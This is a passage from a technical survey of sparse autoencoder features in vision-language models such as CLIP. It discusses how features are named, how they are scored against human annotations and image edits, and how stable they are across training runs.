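Generated pairs improved results slightly on faces and worsened them elsewhere. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept involved. Glasses and hats can be removed from a face without changing the rest of it, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. The gain on faces appeared when GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, but with the smaller Qwen3-VL, random images did better (66.9% against 64.7%).

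When the face experiment was repeated with CLIP embeddings, generated pairs scored 67.3%, so the method works about as well on CLIP as on DINOv3. Scores varied widely between features. Of the 512 features in the main face experiment, 230 (about 45%) got a description scoring above 75% from random images, generated pairs or both. That is a far higher share than the 2% of features with valid names in the Matryoshka SAE, but the standards differ, and a small SAE trained only on artificial faces has an easier task than one covering the whole web.

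### Whether a good score means a correct name

Meissen and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 14 facial attributes whose names they already knew, using directions learned from labels instead of SAE features. With random contrasting images, the generated descriptions scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. But some descriptions were wrong. The pipeline described the direction for "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the one for "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

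A wrong description can score well if the thing it describes usually appears with the right concept. Suppose a feature detects cartons with an F1 score of 0.9, and 80% of images with cartons contain cats and vice versa. Meissen and colleagues show that, if the errors are independent, the label "cat" would score about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A feature that really detected cats, but less reliably, could get the same score. Because the score measures only how well a description predicts the feature on a particular set of images, distinguishing the two explanations requires images where cartons and cats appear separately.

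Bouanani and colleagues test a feature's name by giving it to an image generator and checking whether the resulting images activate the feature more than random images do. If the name is "cat" but the feature detects cartons, most generated images of cats should not activate it. The test is weaker for things that nearly always occur together. If a spiderweb feature is named "spider", the generator may draw a web along with the spider, so the wrong name could pass the test.

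In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) score feature descriptions without showing the language model any images. They divide each image into a grid and caption every square. A language model uses the captions and the feature's activations to propose a description. The same model or another one then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across SAEs trained on DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, this score didn't correlate with standard measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity, and those measures didn't correlate with one another. The SAE with the best reconstruction therefore won't necessarily have the features that are easiest to describe. The method needs features that activate on particular parts of an image, so it doesn't apply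 directly to an SAE trained on CLIP's final embedding.

### Does the word list undo the discovery?

Those who favour discovery can fairly say that a vocabulary applied after training limits how researchers can describe the features, not which features the SAE can find. The suspension-bridge feature existed before anyone added "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary. Researchers can look at the images that activate it, rename it or use it without a name. They can also switch to a better vocabulary later without retraining.

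This defence holds only for people who look at the features themselves. Someone who types "snow" into a search tool built on the 140 valid names, or reads a report of the strongest named concepts in an image, sees only concepts on the word list. They may see fewer than with a predefined set, because a word appears only if some feature matched it closely enough, and adding "glasses" to the naming vocabulary doesn't create a feature for it.

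Multimodal models loosen this restriction because their descriptions don't come from a fixed list. They still tend to describe what is easy to put into words, and a fluent description of a meaningless feature may be harder to recognize as wrong than a name like "specified". With any naming method, it is safer to show each name with its score and some example images, and to list unnamed features by number. Otherwise, researchers will first lose sight of the features that match no common word, which are the ones most likely to surprise them.

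## Testing discovered features against human annotations

A feature can have a fitting name and still fail to activate on most images of that concept. To test this directly, we can compare the feature's activations with human labels marking the concept as present or absent in each image. This requires a concept dataset, but the labels are used to evaluate the features rather than define them.

### Why low error and good example images are not enough

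A low reconstruction error shows that an SAE has kept the information in the embeddings, but not how it has divided that information among its features. For example, CLIP's 768 original coordinates reconstruct an embedding perfectly but are hard to interpret.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on CLIP embeddings of CC3M images. The one with the lowest error left 6.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.7% to 13.6% for the others. It picks features one at a time, always taking the one that best explains what is left of the embedding. The researchers examined about 500 of its features and found that images activating the same feature were hardly more alike than images drawn at random. Similarly, in *SAEBench* (2025), a comparison of more than 200 SAEs trained on language models, Matryoshka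 SAEs detected concepts well but scored worse on the usual measures.

Example images are misleading for a different reason. They don't show which images the feature missed, such as those missed because of absorption. A feature that activates on one dog photograph in twenty could still have only dogs in its top images. Mistakes can also go unnoticed among the top images themselves. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe a feature that seemed to detect sports balls. The four images that activated it most strongly all had to do with tennis, but one showed no ball.

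*Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* describes only a weak consensus about which benchmarks to use for SAEs. One difficulty is that nobody knows which features an SAE should find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* therefore proposes comparing SAEs with dictionaries computed with knowledge of the relevant concepts. Such comparisons make sense geometrically because, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* shows, concept bottleneck models and SAEs both learn directions and combine them with non-negative weights.

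### Matching features to labelled attributes

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as how well features align with concepts that people understand, and they use existing annotations as a proxy for human judgement. The annotations come from CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, which are labelled with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

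A feature counts as present in an image if its activation is above zero, and absent otherwise. The simplest match for an attribute is the single feature with the highest F1 score. This underrates an SAE that has split "dog" into several breeds, because no single feature finds all the dogs. A procedure called fully-binary matching pursuit therefore also builds small groups of features.

Suppose only the first six of ten images contain dogs, and an SAE has four features that might match "dog". The table gives each feature's F1 score and its F0.5 score, a variant that penalizes false alarms more than misses.

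| Feature | Active on images | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Terriers | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Hounds | 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Snow | 6, 9, 10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

One-to-one matching picks "pets". The group procedure works as follows:

1. It picks the feature with the best F0.5 score, which is "terriers", and crosses off the dogs this feature has found. Images 4, 5 and 6 remain.
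2. It scores every feature again on the remaining dogs and picks "hounds". The group counts as active if any member is active, so it now finds dogs 1 to 5 with no false alarms, and its F1 score rises from 0.67 to 0.91.
3. Only image 6 remains, and "snow" is the best candidate. Adding it would bring in images 9 and 10 by mistake and lower the F1 score to 0.86, so the procedure leaves it out and stops.

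The matching score is the average F1 score of these groups over all $A$ attributes:

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l\in S_a} z_l\Big)$$

Here $y_a$ contains the human labels for attribute $a$, $S_a$ is its group of features, and $z_l$ shows where feature $l$ is active. The symbol $\bigvee$ means "any of these". The published formula has "all of these", which must be a misprint because the procedure combines features with "any".

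With this choice, the procedure can handle a concept split across features for narrower cases. It would also fix the earlier example in which an SAE learned "dog" and "dog in snow" but the "dog" feature didn't activate on dogs in snow. However, it can't handle a concept that requires two features at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" splitting into a feature for stripes and one for the belly region. A group of those two features would also activate on every plain belly.

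A larger SAE has more features that could match an annotation, so more matches occur by chance. The matching score of untrained SAEs, whose weights are random, rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

They normally allow up to three features per group, since larger groups brought little improvement. When they allowed up to 20 on one bird SAE, half the attributes needed no more than five. Choosing features that complement each other improves the score considerably. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features trained on COCO, groups of up to ten scored 0.40 above the untrained baseline, while the ten features with the best individual scores gave only 0.16.

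### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

A feature can match a label well just because of which images are in the dataset. If most sports balls in COCO are tennis balls, a feature for tennis matches the label "sports ball" fairly well. To tell a tennis feature from a sports ball feature, Klotz and colleagues needed pairs of images that differ only in the ball.

They made such pairs with the image-editing model Flux2. For birds, they gave the model a photograph and a second image showing the desired attribute, and it changed only that attribute in the photograph, for example turning a solid breast pattern into a spotted one. For COCO, it removed every instance of one kind of object. They did not add objects, because a car pasted into a dining room would look nothing like the images in the dataset.

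Editing often failed, so people had to check the results. They checked every scene in the final set, which kept 2,534 of the 9,000 edited scenes. The final set also kept 2,933 of 3,063 edited birds, but reviewers looked only at those that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs, so roughly a tenth of all unflagged pairs may contain a failed edit or an unwanted change.

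For each pair, the test records whether the group of features matched to the added attribute switches on (+1), switches off (−1) or stays the same (0), and does the same for the removed attribute. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose the group for the added attribute switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, so that $\Delta_{\text{add}}=0.5$. If the group for the removed attribute switches off in 40% and on in 10%, then $\Delta_{\text{rem}}=-0.3$ and the score is 0.8. The maximum score is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, which only have removals.

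A feature group could also react to any edit, so Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups for unedited attributes changed state. This happened in 12% of cases on scenes and 21% on birds, which they describe as low. Random flips in both directions cancel out in the TAPAScore, so they shouldn't inflate it. But 21% is high for a feature that is supposed to respond to a single attribute, even if some flips come from nearly identical attributes or faulty edits.

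### Checking the metrics on SAEs that have learned nothing

A trained SAE should score better on a useful measure of interpretability than an untrained SAE or random activations. Klotz and colleagues ran this check on their own measures and three others. The matching score was clearly lower for both controls, and the TAPAScore dropped almost to zero.

The older measures did worse. Neighbour agreement, which Zaigrajew and colleagues used to compare their SAEs, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections tend to preserve which points are close together, which helps explain this result. The Matryoshka and TopK scores on this measure are therefore no evidence that either SAE has found concepts.

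Another popular measure is the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues proposed in 2025 to test whether a feature responds to one kind of thing. As Grandien and colleagues define it, the score for a feature is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_i a_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}a_i a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $i$ and $j$. Suppose two pictures of dogs have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to a picture of a car. Counting only pairs of different images, a feature that activates fully on the two dogs scores 0.9, and one that activates fully on all three scores 0.63. No labels are necessary.

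Klotz and colleagues found that the average monosemanticity score hardly differed between trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One reason may be that the score's useful range is narrow. Grandien and colleagues report scores of 0.47 for CLIP features that they consider near-random, 0.60 for features from the Matryoshka design of Zaigrajew and colleagues, and an average of only 0.69 when they treated ImageNet's own categories as features. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different image collections, but it suggests that even categories defined by people score only moderately higher than near-random features.

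Defenders of the score can reply that it was meant for single features, not whole SAEs. Klotz and colleagues accept this and say they use the average as a proxy. The reply is fair if a researcher wants to pick out the more coherent features of one SAE, but it doesn't help anyone compare how many concepts two SAEs have found.

Like the similarity measure that Qin and colleagues used, the score tends to be higher for narrower features. In the ImageNet hierarchy, the narrower of two linked categories had the higher score 94% of the time. Grandien and colleagues use the score to measure how specific a feature is.

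### Results on birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP embeddings of each dataset. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, a Matryoshka SAE that nests fixed groups of features, and JumpReLU, which has a learned activation threshold for each feature. The table shows how the results changed with the number of features, with the untrained baseline subtracted from the matching scores.

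| SAE | Birds: match with labels | Birds: response to edits | Scenes: match with labels | Scenes: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Levels off at about 512 to 1,024 | Falls at larger sizes |
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Follows the match | Stable or still rising at larger sizes | Falls at larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows the match | Stable or still rising at larger sizes | Best at 2,048, but lower overall |
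| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Levels off at about 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK results on birds are the clearest warning against judging features only by how well they match labels. As the SAE grew from a few hundred features to 2,048, its features matched the labels better and better, but their response to an actual change in the bird got much worse. The larger SAE had presumably found features, such as those for particular species, that coincide with an attribute in the dataset but don't depend on it.

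Across all the SAEs trained on birds, a better match was associated with a better response to edits. On scenes, the correlation was close to zero for matched groups and negative for single features. A matching score alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature responds to the object in its name.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes as the best compromise. The best sizes for two of the bird SAEs, 256 and 512, are smaller than the number of coordinates in the embedding. This is surprising because SAEs are supposed to need many more features than coordinates to separate concepts that share dimensions.

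The advice may not apply to larger SAEs trained on varied images. The largest SAE here had fewer features than the smallest one Zaigrajew and colleagues trained, and CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, compared with about three million in CC3M. As the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs grew, their error on unseen birds increased, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Their decline in performance on birds may therefore be due more to having too few images than to having too many features. Performance also declined less on DINOv2 embeddings, where the Matryoshka SAE responded best to edited birds at the largest sizes.

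DINOv2 learned from images without captions, yet the best TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on its embeddings matched the bird attributes slightly better than those trained on CLIP's. An embedding model evidently does not need captions for SAE features to match attributes such as colour and shape, at least on bird photographs.

Matching also depends on the number of active features per image. For TopK SAEs with 1,024 features, 16 or 32 active features gave the best compromise between matching the annotations and responding to edits, and matching got much worse above 32. The reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues has hundreds of active features per image, so counting all of them as present would probably give poor matches.

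### Comparison with detectors trained on labels

To see how much the SAEs missed, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each attribute directly on the embeddings, using the human labels. On birds, every SAE matched the labels much less closely than these classifiers. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about bird attributes that the SAEs did not separate into individual features.

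The classifiers had the advantage of learning from labels and weighing every coordinate of the embedding, while each attribute could be matched using only the on-off states of up to three SAE features. This restriction may explain part of the gap. Even so, someone with labels for a particular bird attribute would do better to train a classifier to detect it than to search an SAE for a matching feature.

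Labelled concept vectors are not perfect detectors either. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly these vectors activate on individual image patches. On one dataset of materials and surfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches that contained a concept scored higher than the top 2% of patches from images without it. The strongest activations were much more reliable. With a version of Llama that takes images, detecting COCO objects by their most strongly activated patches gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a single vector representing the whole image. Including activations below the top 5% to 10% for the concept made detection worse.

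Counting every activation above zero as a "yes" may underrate some features. A feature that activates strongly on dogs and faintly on many other things gets a low F1 score, although a higher threshold might make it a good detector. Klotz and colleagues reject such features deliberately, because they don't regard a feature as a single concept if its meaning depends on how strongly it activates. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strengths, and its groups responded less well to edits at nearly every size. But that method did not set a separate threshold for each feature, which would be the more obvious alternative.

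### Whether the features form hierarchies

People arrange concepts in hierarchies, with terriers under dogs and dogs under animals. If an SAE has found the same concepts, its features should form a similar hierarchy. Zaigrajew and colleagues call their Matryoshka SAE hierarchical, but they did not test this in their experiments. Grandien and colleagues did, using SAEs with about 6,100 features each.

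They linked a broad feature to a narrow one if the broad feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the narrow one was, giving more weight to strong activations. They then removed very small clusters, features with too many links, and redundant links. An ordinary TopK SAE had about 2,100 features that fitted into the resulting hierarchy, but nearly all formed only two levels. The Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues had about 3,300, with more than 1,100 at the third level or deeper. In one branch, a feature for birds was linked to one for chickens, which was linked to features for roosters, hens and eggs.

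This supports the word "hierarchical" better than the reconstruction results did. The second level was clearly more specific than the first, although deeper levels hardly differed in specificity. But many of the deeper features may be duplicates. Around 1,700 of them had a sibling under the same broad feature that was active on largely the same images (Jaccard index above 0.5). Zaigrajew and colleagues reported a near-zero average similarity between dictionary vectors, which did not reveal this overlap.

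The activations were also inconsistent in strength. In a sensible hierarchy, strong evidence for a tennis racket is also strong evidence for tennis. In many of the groups, however, the broad feature weakened as the narrow one strengthened, even while both stayed active. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption and found it in every kind of SAE whose hierarchy they could measure. As a result, a user who ranks concepts by strength would see "tennis" ranked lower in the pictures that show it most clearly.

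Forcing a hierarchy on the SAE didn't work. One design assigns each broad feature 16 features that are meant to be narrower from the start. These did activate alongside their broad feature, but the images that activated each one had so little in common that these features were, if anything, more general than the broad ones.

Some branches reflected CLIP's language training instead of visual similarity. Under a feature for "pool", the Matryoshka SAE had features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These are linked by an English word that CLIP learned from captions, even though the SAE was trained only on images.

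### Local and global features

A feature labeled "dog" might respond to the whole animal, to a patch of fur, or to the kind of scene in which dogs appear, and the label doesn't show which. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured which part of the picture a feature depends on, using SAEs trained on patch representations in CLIP's image encoder.

One test runs CLIP on two overlapping crops of the same image, shifted by one patch. The pixels in the overlap are identical, but their surroundings differ. A feature that responds to local content, such as fur or grass, should activate on the same part of the image in both crops, while the activations of a feature that depends on wider context may move. A feature's score is the distance its activation pattern moves, as a fraction of the overlap's diagonal, averaged over the five images that activate the feature most.

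Most features were local. Depending on the version of CLIP, 15% to 32% scored above a cut-off that Ro and colleagues chose from the shape of the score distribution, and were classed as global. These activated mainly on a few patches with unusually large embeddings, which earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. In the examples shown, the top images for global features had less in common than those for local features.

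Ro and colleagues then removed each group of features from the patch embeddings and trained new classifiers on what remained. The table gives the results for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. Segmentation means labelling each part of a scene, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions.

| Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 26.7 |
| Local | 78.3% | 13.9 |
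| Global | 81.3% | 26.4 |

The local features carry most of the detail that segmentation needs. Removing the global features slightly improved classification in all three versions of CLIP, so a simple classifier doesn't need them. However, in a version that processes larger images, removing the local features also improved accuracy, from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the remaining global information was enough to tell the classes apart.

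Like other methods that rely on patches, this one can't be applied to CLIP's final embedding. The tennis feature shows that the problem also occurs there, and editing the image is the more direct way to detect it.

### Concepts that nobody annotated

One objection to all tests against annotations is that they penalise an SAE for discovering concepts the annotations don't include. For example, a feature that responds to birds photographed through a fence will match no bird attribute, even though people would recognise the concept at once.

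The matching score averages over attributes, not features, so it doesn't directly penalise such a feature. An SAE gets the same score whether its unmatched features are interesting concepts or noise. But only a limited number of features can be active in each image, so features for unlabelled concepts may lower the score indirectly by leaving less room for the labelled ones.

The objection is stronger when an SAE feature represents a different concept from the one the annotators labeled. The four top images for one group of features matched to "orange upperparts" all showed orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underparts. "Orange bird" is a good concept, but it scores badly against a label that specifies where the orange is. Some labels are also wrong. The top images for "striped breast" all fit the description, but one of the birds lacked that label.

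Wrong labels can't explain all of the gap between SAEs and classifiers trained on the same birds, because random errors lower both scores. Differences between the SAEs' and annotators' concept boundaries can explain it, because the classifiers learned the annotators' boundaries from the labels, while the SAEs were trained without labels. Other failures are unrelated to the annotators. For example, none of the four top images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. Very few birds in the dataset have them, so the SAE probably had too few examples to learn a feature.

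Annotations are better for measuring whether an SAE has found the concepts on a list than for measuring how many of its features are concepts. If each label can match up to three features, the 80 COCO labels can match at most 240 features, or 6% of an SAE with 4,096. The 312 bird attributes can match at most 23%. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features represent backgrounds or low-level properties that affect the embedding but wouldn't appear on a list of attributes.

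## Testing whether the same concepts come back in another run

If an SAE's features reflect concepts in CLIP, they should come back when researchers train the SAE again with different images or another random seed, which changes its starting weights. Researchers can also check whether captions activate the same features as images do. A feature that appears with only one image collection may reflect that collection more than CLIP. A feature that never responds to captions may represent how photographs look, such as a badly cropped edge, rather than a concept shared by images and text. Researchers can run all of these tests without labelled examples.

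### Matching two dictionaries

Because each run numbers its features differently, the usual test pairs each feature in the first run with exactly one feature in the second, and chooses the pairing that makes the paired dictionary vectors as similar as possible overall. For vectors $d_k$ and $d'_k$ of length one, the score is

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k\cdot d'_{\pi(k)}$$

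where $\pi$ stands for a one-to-one pairing of the $m$ features. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

Suppose the first run has "dog" at (1, 0) and "snow" at (0, 1), and the second run has vectors at (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Pairing them in the order listed gives similarities of 0 and 0.6, an average of 0.3. Swapping the pairs gives 0.8 and 1, so the stability is 0.9. The second run recovers the snow vector exactly, but its closest match to the dog vector also points partly toward snow.

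An average cosine similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the features came back exactly and the rest have no counterpart, or that every feature came back 60 degrees from its original direction. The score also doesn't compare the encoders. Two runs might learn the same vector for snow but activate it on different images, so some researchers also measure how well the activations of paired features correlate.

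### Common features return, rare ones don't

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP and three other vision-language models (SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO.

The seed test compared five SAEs with 4,096 features each, trained on SigLIP2 embeddings. Their average stability was 0.16. The 512 features with the highest energy, meaning average activation, accounted for about 99% of all activation, and their stability was 0.92. The other 3,584 features can therefore have an average similarity of no more than about 0.05 to their partners, which means they hardly match.

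The common features represented things like "red" or "two women". Some rare features also made sense, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain that a yak feature reduces the reconstruction error so little that the SAE doesn't learn it reliably. They advise relying on the high-energy features and treating the others with caution.

That advice is sensible, but following it removes much of the reason for using an SAE. Almost any predefined list would include "red". Researchers hoped an SAE would also find concepts nobody thought to list, many of which are probably rare. More pictures of yaks might make the yak feature return more reliably, but the seed test used only one dataset, so it didn't check this.

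The seed test also covered only SigLIP2. The evidence for CLIP comes from a second experiment, which varied the training mixture from five images per caption to five captions per image. SAEs trained on more captions learned more features for captions. When Papadimitriou and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, the high-energy features stayed in similar places for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. This is encouraging, but it rests on comparing maps by eye. All the mixtures came from COCO, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different collection of photographs would produce the same features.

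### How much depends on the type of SAE

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the seed test on language models. When SAEs with about 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

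Language models are very different from CLIP, but the same ranking appears in vision. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured a stability of 0.71 for an L1 SAE and 0.54 for a TopK SAE on DINOv2. TopK avoids the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, but its concepts are evidently less repeatable across runs.

In the broadest comparison that includes CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues trained six types of SAE on CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and two small language models, with three seeds for each setting. For CLIP, they used activations from the image encoder's penultimate layer, for both whole images and patches, so their results may not apply exactly to the final embedding.

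They suspect that runs disagree partly because the encoder computes activations in a single step, which can give poor results even when the dictionary is right. In artificial data built from 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the same dictionary and solving for the best activations one example at a time raised the correlation to 0.98. During training, poor activations also lead to poor updates to the dictionary.

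Their method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), therefore has no encoder. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. It solves an optimisation problem for each image to find a few non-negative activations, much as SpLiCE does with words.
2. It keeps the active features but recalculates their strengths without the L1 penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
3. It updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty if two features that are active on the same image have very similar vectors.

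Across seeds, ConSDL's dictionary vectors had an average similarity of 0.84 over the four models, and its activations had an average correlation of 0.78. The reported gains imply that the six ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. ConSDL's similarity was only 1.9% higher than that of the best ordinary SAE on that measure, while its correlation was 13.3% higher than the best. On CLIP, about 9,000 of 12,288 ConSDL features had a similarity above 0.7 to their counterparts in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

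The following table shows what each step adds on CLIP, again with 12,288 features.

| Version of the method | Similarity of vectors across seeds | Correlation of activations across seeds | Near-duplicate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving image by image only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 |
| With recalculated strengths | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 |
| With the penalty on similar vectors | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 |
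| With both | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 |

The two versions with the highest scores are also the ones with many duplicate features. If both runs contain a hundred copies of a "dog" feature, every copy has a match in the other run, and the score rises even though the copies represent only one concept. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how many features are near-duplicates.

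Results on artificial data give some reason to care about stability. Across the methods and settings tested, the correlation between agreement across runs and recovery of the ground truth was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. But the artificial data were built as sums of a few directions, which is what an SAE assumes. On real embeddings, that assumption could be wrong, and runs could agree because they all rely on it.

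ConSDL's features were more repeatable but not much better at detecting classes. On six image collections, the best single ConSDL feature for each class had an average precision of 0.52 on CLIP, compared with 0.49 for the best ordinary SAE. With five features per class, that SAE scored slightly higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.55. ConSDL also takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

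The concepts found can also depend on the number of features. With 3,072 features, ConSDL had one for golden retrievers. With 12,288, it had at least six related ones, including features for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever feature at both sizes (similarities of 0.99 and 0.98). Retraining with another seed can't show whether the natural concept is the retriever or its tail, because each may come back reliably at a different number of features.

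### Tying dictionary vectors to real images

Fel and colleagues make runs agree by restricting where dictionary vectors can go. In an ordinary SAE, a vector can point anywhere, including directions unlike any image. In an Archetypal SAE, each vector must be a weighted average of real data points, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Averaging over millions of points is impractical, so the method first summarises the data as 32,000 cluster centres $C$. The dictionary is then

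$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one feature, and $\Lambda$ allows a small departure from the average. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance stayed at about 89%. Fel and colleagues also tested stability on SigLIP, but not on CLIP. Choi and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

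Part of the gain may come from giving the runs a common starting point. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary vector starts at a cluster centre, so two runs that use the same centres in the same order start with the same dictionary. They would then tend to agree even if many other dictionaries fitted the data equally well. High stability is also easy to get by giving up accuracy. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, matched the Archetypal SAE's stability but explained only 55% of the variance.

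A separate test suggests that the restriction also helps features match types of object. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each type of object had a feature that detected it. On SigLIP, accuracy was 83% for TopK and 96% for the Archetypal SAE. However, the SAEs had exactly as many features as there were types of object, and nobody knows that number for ordinary photographs.

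### Whether images and captions share features

CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so a natural "snow" feature might be expected to respond to both. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this with a modality score, which is the share of a feature's average activation that comes from images:

$$\frac{\bar a_{\text{image}}}{\bar a_{\text{image}}+\bar a_{\text{text}}}$$

A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, 0 means only to text, and 0.5 means equally to both. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Weighting features by energy made the split even clearer, because almost all the activation came from features that respond to only one modality.

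However, many of these features did not point in a direction that separates images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's sparsity rule. Suppose a feature for snow has a value of 0.30 in photographs and 0.25 in captions, and the rule keeps only values above 0.28. The feature will then respond only to photographs, although the captions contain nearly as much of its direction. A feature may therefore seem to belong to one modality more because of the SAE's cut-off than because of CLIP itself.

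If images and captions use different features, something still has to make their embeddings similar. The bridge score measures how much each pair of features contributes. For an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[a_i^{\text{image}}\,a_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

averaged over matching images and captions. Suppose a surfboard feature has an activation of 0.5 on every image, a surfing feature has 0.4 on every caption, and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the vectors were perpendicular, it would be zero, however often the two features were active together.

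The bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average dot product between a reconstructed image embedding and its reconstructed caption embedding, leaving out the SAE's offset. The score is therefore a useful way to break similarity down by feature pair, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two features share a meaning. Two features that are active on every image and caption could score highly without helping CLIP tell the right caption from a wrong one. The links in the examples do look sensible, such as those between a visual feature for surfboards and several features for related descriptions.

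Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, dispute the idea that separate features do most of this work. They assume that a concept shared by images and captions should have the same average squared activation in both. During training, they add a small reward when an image and its caption activate similar features:

$$-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(a_n^{\text{image}},a_n^{\text{text}}\big)$$

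with $\beta$ around 0.0001. They trained SAEs with and without this term on a million LAION embeddings from each of six models related to CLIP.

The extra term barely changed reconstruction, but it did change the features. In an ordinary SAE trained on CLIP ViT-B/32, shared features contributed about a third as much as single-modality features to the match between images and captions. With the extra term, they contributed more than four times as much as single-modality features. This ratio rose more than tenfold only in CLIP ViT-B/32. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, although the paper describes an increase of more than tenfold across models.

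Removing the single-modality features also nearly closed the gap between image and text embeddings. Image-text retrieval barely declined in five of the six models, but recall fell by 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32. A few of the removed features had very high energy and mostly marked an embedding as an image or a text. This makes the stability of high-energy features a little less impressive, since a feature that marks an embedding as an image would presumably return in every run.

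Because the extra term rewards the SAE for finding shared features, it might create shared concepts that aren't in the data. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data. When images and text used different directions for the same concept, SAEs with and without the term recovered the dictionary equally well, so the term did not seem to create false shared concepts. When the directions were identical, the term raised the accuracy of matched activations from 29% to 52%.

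Still, the method needs matching captions for its training images, which brings in more human language. Captions also leave out some of what images show. If people photograph snow more often than they mention it, a snow feature need not be equally active for images and captions. The safest conclusion is that the same CLIP embeddings allow both a mostly separate and a mostly shared set of features, and that the training objective affects which one an SAE finds. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained separate SAEs for images and captions, but their results don't resolve this because they compared reconstruction errors, not individual features.

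### Shared activation without shared meaning

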